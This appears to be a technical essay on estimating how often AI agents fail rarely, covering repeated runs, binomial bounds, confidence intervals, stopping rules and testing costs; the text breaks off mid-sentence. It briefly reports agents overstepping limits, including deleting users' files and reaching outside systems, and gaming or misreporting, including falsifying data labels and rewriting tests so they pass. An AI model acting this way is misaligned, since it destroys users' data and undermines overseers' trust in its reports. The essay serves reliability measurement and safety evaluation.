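# Estimating rare failure rates of AI agents from repeated runs in a fixed environment

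## Repeated runs from one fixed starting state: what is random and what is estimated

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools to open files, run commands, query a database or work through a website. It acts in steps, reading the result of each before taking the next. An ordinary program started twice from the same state will normally do the same thing both times, but an agent often won't, because its model picks each action partly at random. Most of the differences are harmless, such as in wording or which file the agent opens first. But one run in a thousand, or one in a hundred thousand, may end with the agent doing something it should never do, so anyone who wants to use the agent has reason to ask how often that happens.

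Engineers have long asked how likely other machines are to fail. For the protection systems of nuclear power stations, the standard measure is the probability of failure on demand (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*). Agents differ from these systems in two ways that help with estimation. A tester can restart an agent from exactly the same state as often as the budget allows, and anyone with full access to the model can compute the probability it assigned to each action the agent took.

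Coding agents already have millions of users, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). They work directly on the files on the user's own machine and sometimes destroy them. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), described a handful of reports of the model GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. Most often, the agent was running without a sandbox (a barrier that limits what it can touch). The model tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. In YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, a catalogue of 207 incidents and exploits involving agents, deletions make up 39% of the cases where the kind of damage is known. These counts leave out the runs that went well, so nobody can tell from them how likely the next run is to go wrong.

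Suppose a folder holds a half-finished program, some temporary files and a database called ledger.db. A developer tells a coding agent to delete the temporary files, get the program's tests to pass again, and keep ledger.db. The agent nearly always does this. Rarely, it writes a delete command that is too broad and deletes ledger.db as well.

The *environment* is everything the agent acts on and gets output from, which here means the folder, the command line and the test program. The *task* is the folder in this starting state plus this one instruction. A *run* is one complete attempt, and a *reset* restores the folder to its starting state, byte for byte, along with any random seeds in the environment (the numbers from which programs generate their "random" choices). The *failure* is the event that ledger.db is missing or altered when the run ends. A *grader*, here a short program that compares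 the file with a saved copy, checks whether that happened. The wording of the failure definition matters because an agent that deletes ledger.db, notices, and restores it from a backup has not failed under this definition, but would have failed under "a command removed ledger.db at any point".

### Where chance enters

A language model writes its actions in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it takes the whole history so far (the instruction, its own earlier text, and the environment's responses) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the history, and repeats the process. Researchers call the resulting rule the agent's policy. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a map from histories to probability distributions over actions.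 The environment stays still while the model writes. It responds once per complete action, so there may be hundreds of random draws before anything happens in the folder. *CAPO* (2026) includes this once-per-action response in its mathematics.

Each token drawn becomes part of the history for later tokens, so small differences spread. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, running each problem ten times in each of twelve configurations. For one model at its usual settings, the median position of the first difference between two runs of the same problem was the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through the run.

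One pair of runs shows what can follow. The task was to add a method to a component of Django, a toolkit for building web sites. The two runs agreed for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for the component by name, the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first agent went on to search inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded. (Both ran at temperature 0, a setting that should always take the likeliest token, so the split came from noise in the surrounding machinery and not from deliberate sampling. The snowballing works the same way in either case.)

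The opening words of a run do not fully determine its result. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, and many still reach the same result in different ways. For example, two runs of the ledger task can differ in almost every sentence and both leave ledger.db untouched.

### The probability of a run

Write $x$ for the task, $a_t$ for the agent's action at step $t$, $o_t$ for the environment's answer, and $h_t$ for the history just before the action. A run of $T$ steps then has the probability

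$$P(\text{run}\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;\times\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}e(o_t\mid x,h_t,a_t).$$

In the first product, $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model writes action $a_t$ after history $h_t$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in that action. In the second product, $e$ is the probability of each response from the environment.

Now suppose the environment is deterministic and the tester resets it before each run. The same commands in the same order then always produce the same answers. Each factor $e$ equals 1 for the answer that actually comes back, and only the first product is left:

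$$P(\text{run}\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t).$$

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on the same step in a proof about training. With deterministic transitions, the prompt and the earlier actions determine the current state. This is useful in practice because a tester with access to the model can calculate every factor in the first product, whereas nobody has a formula for how a live website will respond. *InterQ-RL* (2026) points out that if two models face the same environment under the same rules, the environment's factors cancel when one model's probability for a run is divided by the other's. This holds even if the environment is random, so comparing two models does not require deterministic transitions. Methods that draw runs from an altered model and then correct for the alteration depend on this cancellation.

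The failure rate of the task is the total probability of all the runs that end in failure:

$$p=\sum_{\text{failing runs}}P(\text{run}\mid x).$$

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) writes the rate this way for single model outputs, and the same expression applies to whole runs.

Suppose that in the ledger task the agent first lists the folder's contents in 999 runs out of 1,000. It writes the fatal delete command in one of every 200,000 runs where it lists the contents, and in one of every 200 where it doesn't. The first group adds 0.999 × 1/200,000 to the sum and the second adds 1/1,000 × 1/200. Each term is about five in a million, so $p$ is about one in 100,000. About half of all failures come from a thousandth of the runs, so a method that could find those runs would save a lot of work.

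For a real agent, the sum over all possible runs has too many terms to write out. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards, has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token outputs, and an agent's run can last many thousands of tokens. We therefore have to estimate the failure rate by sampling runs.

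### Repeated runs as yes-or-no trials

Seen from outside, a run of the ledger task is a toss of a very lopsided coin. It comes up "failure" with probability $p$ and "no failure" with probability $1-p$. If the tosses are independent, the number of failures $K$ in $n$ runs follows the binomial distribution,

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k},$$

with an average of $np$. At one in 100,000, a million runs would produce ten failures on average, and the actual count would usually land within three or so of ten. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, model agents in this way and stress that the underlying probability is a fixed number for a given agent, task and grader. Chance decides the outcomes, and the tester's uncertainty is about $p$.

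Treating runs as coin flips requires every run to have the same $p$ and no run's outcome to affect the next. Resetting the environment between runs largely ensures both. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, or if an earlier run leaves a stray copy of ledger.db in the folder, the later runs are attempts at a different task. For this reason, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit the assumption to "reset" sessions and exclude agent workflows in which one task's outcome affects another's through memory or tools. That exclusion doesn't apply to the ledger case as long as each whole run is counted as one trial. The steps within a run depend heavily on each other, but this doesn't violate the assumption because only the run's final yes or no is counted.

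The agent must also stay the same, including the model version, the surrounding software and the temperature, and so must the grader. But the seed the software uses to sample the model's tokens must change between runs. If a tester resets it each time, a thousand runs will be copies of a single run, apart from stray noise, and the tester will count either no failures or a thousand.

The environment does not have to be deterministic. If the task included a simulated user whose random answers were drawn afresh in every run, the runs would still be independent trials, and $p$ would include the user's randomness as well as the model's. Determinism makes the probability of a run easy to calculate, but it isn't needed for counting failures. Real test set-ups meet all these conditions only approximately, and how much that distorts a measured rate is a separate question.

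### Three rates that go by one name

So far there has been one task. A benchmark has many, and then "the agent's failure rate" can mean three different numbers.

The *per-task failure rate*, $p_i$ for task $i$, answers the developer's question: if this agent got this very job again and again, how often would it lose ledger.db? The *average over a fixed list* of $m$ tasks,

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i,$$

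answers a question about the list, for instance which of two agents does better on it. The *average over a population* weights each possible task $x$ by how often it comes up, $D(x)$:

$$\mu=\sum_{x}D(x)\,p(x).$$

That is how often the agent will fail at the work people actually give it, which is what a company wants to know before release. Reliability engineers call $D$ the operational profile.

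Milletarì and Kundu give a small example in which the per-task failure rates, the average over a task list and the population rate all differ. An agent fails at one task 80% of the time and at another 20% of the time. A list with each task on it once has an average failure rate of 50%. But if the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, the population rate is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%. When failures are rare, these rates can differ by much larger factors. If a list contains the ledger task, which has a failure rate of one in 100,000, and 99 tasks that never fail, the list's average is one in ten million. If jobs like the ledger task make up a tenth of real use and the rest never fails, the population rate is one in a million.

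The right average to estimate depends on the claim. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends the average over the fixed list of problems for reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, because a repeat of the test would use those problems again. When the problems represent a wider class of tasks, the target is the average over that population. Enough runs can estimate the fixed-list average to any desired precision, but not the population average. Milletarì and Kundu explain that even perfect knowledge of the listed tasks leaves the unlisted ones unknown, and that extra runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative list.

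Published figures mix all of these. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* gives a per-task rate: Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, caught OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsifying data labels 0.17% of the time in one simulated research task. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found three incidents of its models reaching the real systems of outside organisations in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. That is about one in 47,000, but it pools runs from a whole collection of tests, and a few of those tests may account for all the risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation over more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex, which comes closer to a population. The unit can also differ. Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions,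 which are single stretches of model output. A run may contain dozens of completions, so the rate per run could be dozens of times higher.

### Why one in a million is worth measuring

The expected number of failures is the rate times the number of runs. At one in a million, an agent that people start a million times a day will fail once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is

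$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%.$$

If an agent fails on average once in a million runs, a test of a thousand runs before release has a 99.9% chance of showing no failure. If the agent then runs a million times a day after release, the chance of at least one failure within a week is 99.9%. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) starts from this mismatch between testing and use.

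The average of one failure a day depends only on having the right population rate. The 63% figure also requires failures to be independent, which *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) explicitly assumes and calls a first-order approximation. If failures cluster, for example because thousands of users set the same failure-prone job on the same morning, the same average would mean many days with few or no failures and a few days with very many.

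A tester who can pay for 10,000 runs could simply run the unaltered agent 10,000 times on the ledger task and count the failures, which is called direct sampling. If the failure rate is one in 100,000, the count will be zero about nine times out of ten, and the tester will learn little beyond an upper bound on the rate. A tester more interested in the population of tasks would run 10,000 different tasks once each, while one interested in consistency might run 1,250 tasks eight times each and measure how often the agent succeeds all eight times.

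The remaining plans are meant to produce more failures, or near-failures, from the same budget. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and correct for the alteration with importance weights. They estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model and shift the budget towards partial outputs that look likely to end in the failure. Pernice and Aranguri measure the failure in altered models where it is common, then extrapolate the trend to the model whose rate they want.

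## Counting failures over many runs: bounds, and how many runs are needed

The simplest way to find out how often an agent deletes ledger.db is to run it many times and count. Direct sampling works on any agent that a tester can start, including one behind a paid interface that hides the model's probabilities. It also requires no theory of why the agent fails. If half of the failures follow some odd opening move that nobody thought of, they appear in the count in proportion to how often they occur, whereas a search guided by expectations could miss them. A tester who kept the records of a million runs can also go back and count other failures, such as how often the agent rewrote a test to make it pass. The error of the result depends only on the numbers of runs and failures, through formulas that an outsider can check in a minute. The main drawback is that direct sampling requires many runs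 when failures are rare.

### The estimate and its error

If $K$ of $n$ runs end in the failure, the estimate of the per-task failure rate is $\hat p=K/n$. Over many repetitions of the whole test, this averages out to the true rate $p$. A single run has variance $p(1-p)$, so the standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the truth, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For rare failures the size of the error matters only in relation to the rate. An error of 0.001 is trivial if the rate is 0.1 and hopeless if it is 0.00001. Dividing by $p$ gives

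$$\frac{\text{SE}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, however many runs it took. The relative error is about 50% with 4 failures, 20% with 25, and 10% with 100.

At a failure rate of one in 100,000, collecting 100 failures takes 10 million runs on average. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, get the same number by setting the standard error to one in a million and solving for $n$. They conclude that direct sampling is infeasible at such rates on a limited budget.

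With 10 million runs, the standard error is 10% of the true failure rate, so the estimate lands within 10% of the truth only about two times in three. For it to do so 95% of the time, 1.96 standard errors must equal at most 10% of the true rate. That requires 1.96² × 100, or about 384 failures, and so about 38 million runs.

### What a clean record rules out

Often the tester doesn't need to know the rate, only that it lies below some limit. This is much cheaper. If the agent fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs in a row all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound $p_U$ is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

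$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is poor for very few runs. At seven runs, it is about 8 percentage points too high, according to the documentation of *evalpower*, a software package for this kind of calculation. With thousands of runs, the error is negligible.

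Solving for $n$ gives the number of failure-free runs needed for a given bound. For comparison, the last column shows the average number of runs needed to see 100 failures.

| Failure rate | Clean runs for a 95% bound | Clean runs for a 99% bound | Runs for about 100 failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 1,000,000 |
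| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 100,000,000 |

The 95% means that if an agent's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 runs or higher, a test of 2,995 runs has at least a 95% chance of including a failure.

An agent whose failure rate is below the limit can still fail the test. Suppose the limit is one in 1,000 and the agent's true rate is one in 10,000. Its chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure is only 74%. If the true rate is one in 2,000, the chance drops to 22%. A tester who expects occasional failures can plan a longer test that allows one. About 4,740 runs with at most one failure also put the 95% bound at one in 1,000, and the agent with a true rate of one in 10,000 then has a 92% chance of passing. The tester must decide how many failures to allow before starting the test.

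Typical tests of agents use far fewer runs than any in the table. Khurdi's *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage agents do in business software, ran many tasks 8 or 16 times each. For tasks with no damage, the 95% interval for the damage rate extends to 36.9% after 8 runs and 20.6% after 16. (These intervals are two-sided, with 2.5% at each end. The one-sided 95% bound for 16 clean runs is 17.1%.) Khurdi labels such tasks "no damage observed", and 16 runs can't support a stronger label.

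Runs without a clear verdict can make a bound much weaker, especially when the failure being measured is rare. Suppose that 30 of 29,956 runs crash before the grader can check the file, and the rest are clean. If the tester drops the 30, the bound is about one in 10,000. If the tester counts them all as failures because the crashes might hide deletions, the bound is about one in 740.

### Intervals for small counts

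The interval most people learn first is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. Because the true $p$ is unknown, testers usually compute the standard error from the estimate, as $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. With no failures, $\hat p=0$, so the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to the single point zero. After 16 runs without a failure, this would imply that the agent never fails. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, has the same problem, because every resample of those 16 runs also contains no failures.

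Three better methods are in common use:

- **Clopper-Pearson** works from the binomial distribution itself. The upper end is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which a count as high would have a probability of 2.5%.
- **Wilson** keeps the bell curve but computes the standard error from each candidate rate $p$ instead of from $\hat p$. It includes every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the estimate. A candidate above zero has a standard error above zero, so the interval doesn't collapse.
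- **Beta-Bernoulli** is Bayesian. It starts from a prior belief about the rate, usually that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and updates it with the data. The result is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+K$ and $1+n-K$, and the interval is its middle 95%.

Here is what they give for the ledger task after 1,000 runs, in failures per 1,000 runs:

| Method (95%, two-sided) | 0 failures in 1,000 runs | 2 failures in 1,000 runs |
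|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0 to 0 | −0.77 to 4.77 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 3.68 | 0.24 to 7.21 |
| Wilson | 0 to 3.83 | 0.55 to 7.26 |
| Beta-Bernoulli, uniform prior | 0.03 to 3.68 | 0.62 to 7.20 |

For two failures, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is well below those of the other three intervals. Those three have nearly the same upper limit, which is the limit that matters for safety, but their lower limits differ more.

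Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bowyer et al. recommend Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals, which stayed close to their stated level, over Clopper-Pearson intervals, which contained the true rate more often than their stated level and so are wider than necessary.

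That simulation spread the true rates evenly, so hardly any were as extreme as one in 1,000. For rare failures, the normal interval's coverage can be far below 92.5%. If the true rate is one in 1,000, about 37% of tests with 1,000 runs show no failures, and the normal interval is then 0 to 0, which excludes the true rate. Calculated from the binomial distribution, coverage in this case is 63% for the normal interval, 92% for Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli, and 98% for Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson's wider intervals are therefore worth having in this range, since it is the only one of the four methods that guarantees its stated level at every rate. The misses of Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli are fairly harmless here, though, because they happen when three or more failures occur and the whole interval lies above the true rate, so the tester overestimates how often the agent fails.

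### Telling two agents apart

Suppose that agent A loses ledger.db once in 1,000 runs and agent B once in 2,000. Bjarnason and colleagues give the standard calculation of how many repetitions will reveal a difference between two benchmark scores. With the variances of single yes-or-no runs in place of theirs, it becomes

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\bigr]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

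Here $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and $z_\beta=0.84$ gives 80% power, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. Substituting the two rates gives $7.85\times 0.0014988/0.00000025$, or about 47,000 runs per agent.

In that many runs, A should fail about 47 times and B about 24 times. If the two agents were equally bad, each of those 71 failures would be equally likely to come from either agent, like a fair coin toss. A split of 47 to 24 is 2.7 standard deviations from even. The test requires 1.96, which leaves a reasonable margin in case chance makes the actual split more even.

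Detecting a halving of the failure rate again takes a fixed number of failures, about 47 from the worse agent, as long as failures are rare. Telling a rate of one in 100,000 from one in 200,000 therefore takes about 4.7 million runs of each agent. Larger gaps take fewer runs to detect. For one in 1,000 against one in 10,000, the formula gives about 10,600 runs each, but the better agent is then expected to fail only once, so the bell-curve approximation is rough and an exact test is safer.

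Suppose the counts are more typical of those seen in practice, with A failing twice in 1,000 runs and B never failing in 1,000. Fisher's exact test, the classical test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.5, because if the agents were equally reliable, both failures would come from the same agent half the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples. They prefer to draw a rate for each agent from its Beta distribution many times and count how often A's is higher, which here is about 88% of the time. The p-value is calculated by assuming the agents are equally reliable, whereas the 88% estimates the probability that A's failure rate is higher and depends on the uniform prior. Neither result is a strong basis for choosing between the agents.

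### When to stop

A tester rarely knows beforehand how many runs will produce 100 failures. One solution is to choose the number of failures in advance and run until that many occur. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) traces this rule to Haldane in 1945, and *Estimation of a Probability with Guaranteed Normalized Mean Absolute Error* (2009) applies it to the simulation of communication systems, where engineers need to know the fraction of bits received incorrectly.

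If the tester stops at the $r$-th failure, on run $N$, the estimated failure rate is $(r-1)/(N-1)$. The plain ratio $r/N$ would be slightly too high on average, because the test always ends on a failure. The test runs longer when failures are rarer. Reaching 100 failures takes about 100,000 runs at a rate of one in 1,000 and about 10 million at one in 100,000, and the relative error is about 10% in both cases.

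There is also a guarantee that doesn't depend on the bell curve. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) proves that the ratio of failures to runs is within a relative error $\beta$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the tester stops as soon as the number of failures exceeds

$$\frac{(1+\beta)\ln(2/\delta)}{(1+\beta)\ln(1+\beta)-\beta}.$$

For 10% precision at 95% confidence, that means 839 failures. The bell-curve approximation gave 384, so guaranteeing the precision takes roughly twice as many runs. Other kinds of guarantee can require far more. One rule in Wu and Kawai (2025), *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods*, sets the number of runs from the absolute error alone, without using the fact that the rate is small. It requires 1.8 trillion runs to estimate the rate to within one in a million at 95% confidence.

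If a test runs until it reaches a set number of failures, the number of runs and their cost have no limit unless the tester sets a cap. If the test reaches the cap with too few failures, the tester can still report the ordinary Clopper-Pearson upper bound for the count so far, because only tests with more failures would have ended early.

Stopping when the estimate seems to have settled can end a test too early. Wu and Kawai simulated a rule of this type, which ends the test once one more observation would hardly move the average. They used data from an exponential distribution and aimed for an error below 0.1 in 95% of tests. The rule stopped after 129 observations on average and met the target only 74.3% of the time, whereas a rule based on the standard error took 431 observations and met it 95.7% of the time. This happens because one more observation moves an average of $n$ observations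 by roughly $1/n$, so every average settles eventually, whether or not it is near the true value.

The problem is worse with rare failures, because the estimate stays at zero until the first failure. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, 95% of tests will show no failure in the first 50 runs, so their estimates will be stable but wrong.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* found that estimated failure rates stabilise after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt, and suggests stopping there. This is reasonable for the study's data, because the failure rates ran from about 1% to 20% and the estimates pooled 90 prompts. Fifty responses per prompt make 4,500 in total. Even at the lowest failure rate, 1.26%, about 57 of these are failures, enough for a relative error of 13%.

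The recommendation does not work for a single task that fails once in 1,000 runs. Fifty runs will most likely produce no failures, which gives an upper bound of 5.8%, or 58 times the true rate. If a failure does occur, the estimate will be at least one in 50, or 20 times the true rate. Pooling 90 such tasks would help estimate their average failure rate, but the 4,500 runs would still yield only four or five failures.

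Extending a test because of its result is a subtler mistake. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 runs to show a rate below one in 1,000, sees one failure, and continues to 4,742 runs, where one failure in total would still give that bound. Either test is valid if planned in advance. But running the second only after the first fails gives an agent with a rate of exactly one in 1,000 two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Extending the test again would raise it further, as would discarding the failed test and starting over with the same agent.

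### Which tasks to repeat

With many tasks and a limited budget, running each task equally often may not be the best plan. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) looked for a better one in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They studied single responses rather than agent runs, using 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of risky requests. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered each prompt 5 times and then 150 times in a separate round.

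Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 150 hardly changed the average failure rate, which went from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen and stayed at 0.63% for Gemma. But the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate across the list, but far too few to find the prompts that can produce failures.

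A classifier trained on the first round's results, using the wording and meaning of the prompts, then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% of this ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed in the second round for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from a random ranking. For Qwen, the simpler method of ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well (2.40 times the chance rate, against 2.54 for the classifier).

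That helps in finding failures, but about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth. The authors warn that a low score doesn't show a prompt to be safe. The second round didn't find everything either, because a prompt that fails once in 1,000 times has only a 14% chance of failing at all in 150 responses. By the same arithmetic, a grader that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 would list 14% of perfectly safe prompts as failures. The grader in this study agreed with a human on 80% of 200 sampled responses, so some of the hidden failures may be grading errors.

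Hunting for failures and estimating their average rate call for different arithmetic. The failure rate among tasks that someone picked because they looked dangerous is no estimate for the whole list. To estimate the average over $m$ tasks from uneven numbers of runs, the tester computes each task's rate separately and then gives every task equal weight. The variance of the result is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i},$$

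and for a fixed total number of runs it is smallest when each $n_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. A task that fails 100 times as often should therefore get about 10 times as many runs.

This saves more runs when the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. Take 100 tasks, one of which fails once in 100 runs. If the other 99 each fail once in 10,000 runs, the best allocation needs 40% fewer runs than an even one for the same precision. If they each fail once in a million runs, it needs about one twenty-fifth as many. But the tester has to guess the rates first. A short pilot will show no failures on nearly every task, and a tester who treats those tasks' failure rates as zero will give them no further runs and never find out how much they contribute. Every task therefore needs some minimum number of runs, which reduces the savings.

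### What the runs cost

The 60,000 coding runs of Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. This is more than any of their three models can hold in memory at once, so the figure must include the history that the software resends to the model at every step. The researchers ran two of the models on their own hardware, where 40,000 runs took about 3,500 hours of A100 GPU time, or just over five minutes of GPU time per run.

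Prices per token vary widely between models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* puts the cost of generating and grading 11,250 short responses at 95 cents, or about 5 cents per million tokens. The table below assumes a price of 1 dollar per million tokens, chosen for easy scaling rather than taken from any provider.

| Aim, for one task | Runs | Tokens | Cost in dollars | Processor hours |
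|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% bound of 1 in 1,000, no failures | 2,995 | 1.3 billion | 1,300 | 260 |
| 95% bound of 1 in 10,000, no failures | 29,956 | 12.8 billion | 12,800 | 2,600 |
| Tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, both agents | 94,000 | 40 billion | 40,000 | 8,200 |
| 95% bound of 1 in 100,000, no failures | 299,572 | 128 billion | 128,000 | 26,000 |
| Measure 1 in 100,000 to within 10% (one standard error) | 10 million | 4.3 trillion | 4.3 million | 875,000 |

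At these prices, a small team could afford to establish a bound of one in 10,000 on a task it cares about, and a large company could afford one in 100,000. Measuring a rate of one in 100,000 would take a single processor a century. Because the runs are independent, a thousand processors could finish in five weeks at the same total cost. Shorter tasks cost proportionally less. If the ledger task took 20,000 tokens per run, every figure in the cost column would fall by a factor of about 21. The table covers only one task and one version of the agent, so the count has to restart from zero whenever the developer changes the model.

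## One run on each of many tasks: the case for it and what it costs leaderboards

Few people run one task 3,000 times. Testers usually run the agent once on each of the hundreds of tasks in a benchmark and report the share it completes. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this single-run score as standard practice in research papers, model releases and public leaderboards. If failure means not completing the task, one minus the score estimates the average failure rate. There is a good statistical argument for running each task only once, even though chance affects every run.

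### Why a new task beats a repeat

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The benchmark score then estimates the agent's score over that population. This estimate can be off by chance because the questions drawn are unusually hard or easy, because the agent does unusually well or badly on them, or both.

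Take $N$ tasks with $K$ runs of each. (From here on, $K$ counts runs per task and no longer failures.) The between-task variance $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the per-task failure rates $p_i$ across the population. The within-task variance $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. The variance of the measured average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/K}{N}.$$

Repeats shrink only the within-task part, whereas new tasks shrink both parts. If the budget allows $B=NK$ runs in total, replacing $N$ by $B/K$ turns the variance into

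$$\frac{K\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{B},$$

which rises with $K$ whenever tasks differ in difficulty. One run per task is therefore the best use of the budget, provided the supply of tasks is unlimited.

Miller considers a case where the success rates of the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $\sigma_b^2=1/12$ and $\sigma_w^2=1/6$. Answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. If the extra answers went to new questions instead, doubling the total number of answers would cut the variance by half, and quadrupling it would cut the variance by three quarters.

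Single runs also make the error easy to calculate. The two variances always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average rate over the population, so the standard error is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/N}$ and the tester doesn't need to know either variance separately.

The case for running each task once is even stronger when failures are rare. If a tester draws 2,995 tasks at random, runs each once and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the population's failure rate is one in 1,000, the same bound that 2,995 clean runs of a single task give for that task. Running 300 tasks ten times each takes 3,000 runs but does not give that bound. One in every 1,000 tasks might fail every time while the rest never fail, and a random draw of 300 tasks would then have a 74% chance of including none that fail. Repeating the 300 tasks cannot reveal failures in tasks that were not drawn, so the 3,000 clean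 runs guarantee only the bound that 300 single runs would, about one in 100.

### Tasks that come in groups

The formula assumes that the tester draws each task independently. Many benchmarks instead contain groups of related questions, for example several about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten about different passages. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

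$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Bigr)^{2}}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar s$ is the overall average, and $n$ is the number of questions. The inner sum adds the deviations from $\bar s$ of the scores in group $c$, and the formula squares this total rather than each deviation. If the scores in a group tend to lie on the same side of the average, their deviations add together and the error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the result is close to the uncorrected error.

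The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions in 588 groups. For an Anthropic model on this test, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which puts each of 250 maths problems in ten languages, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. Agent benchmarks have groups too, such as several bugs in the same program.

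Repeated runs of one task also form a group, and Miller warns against treating all $NK$ results as independent. Doing so understates the variance by a factor of

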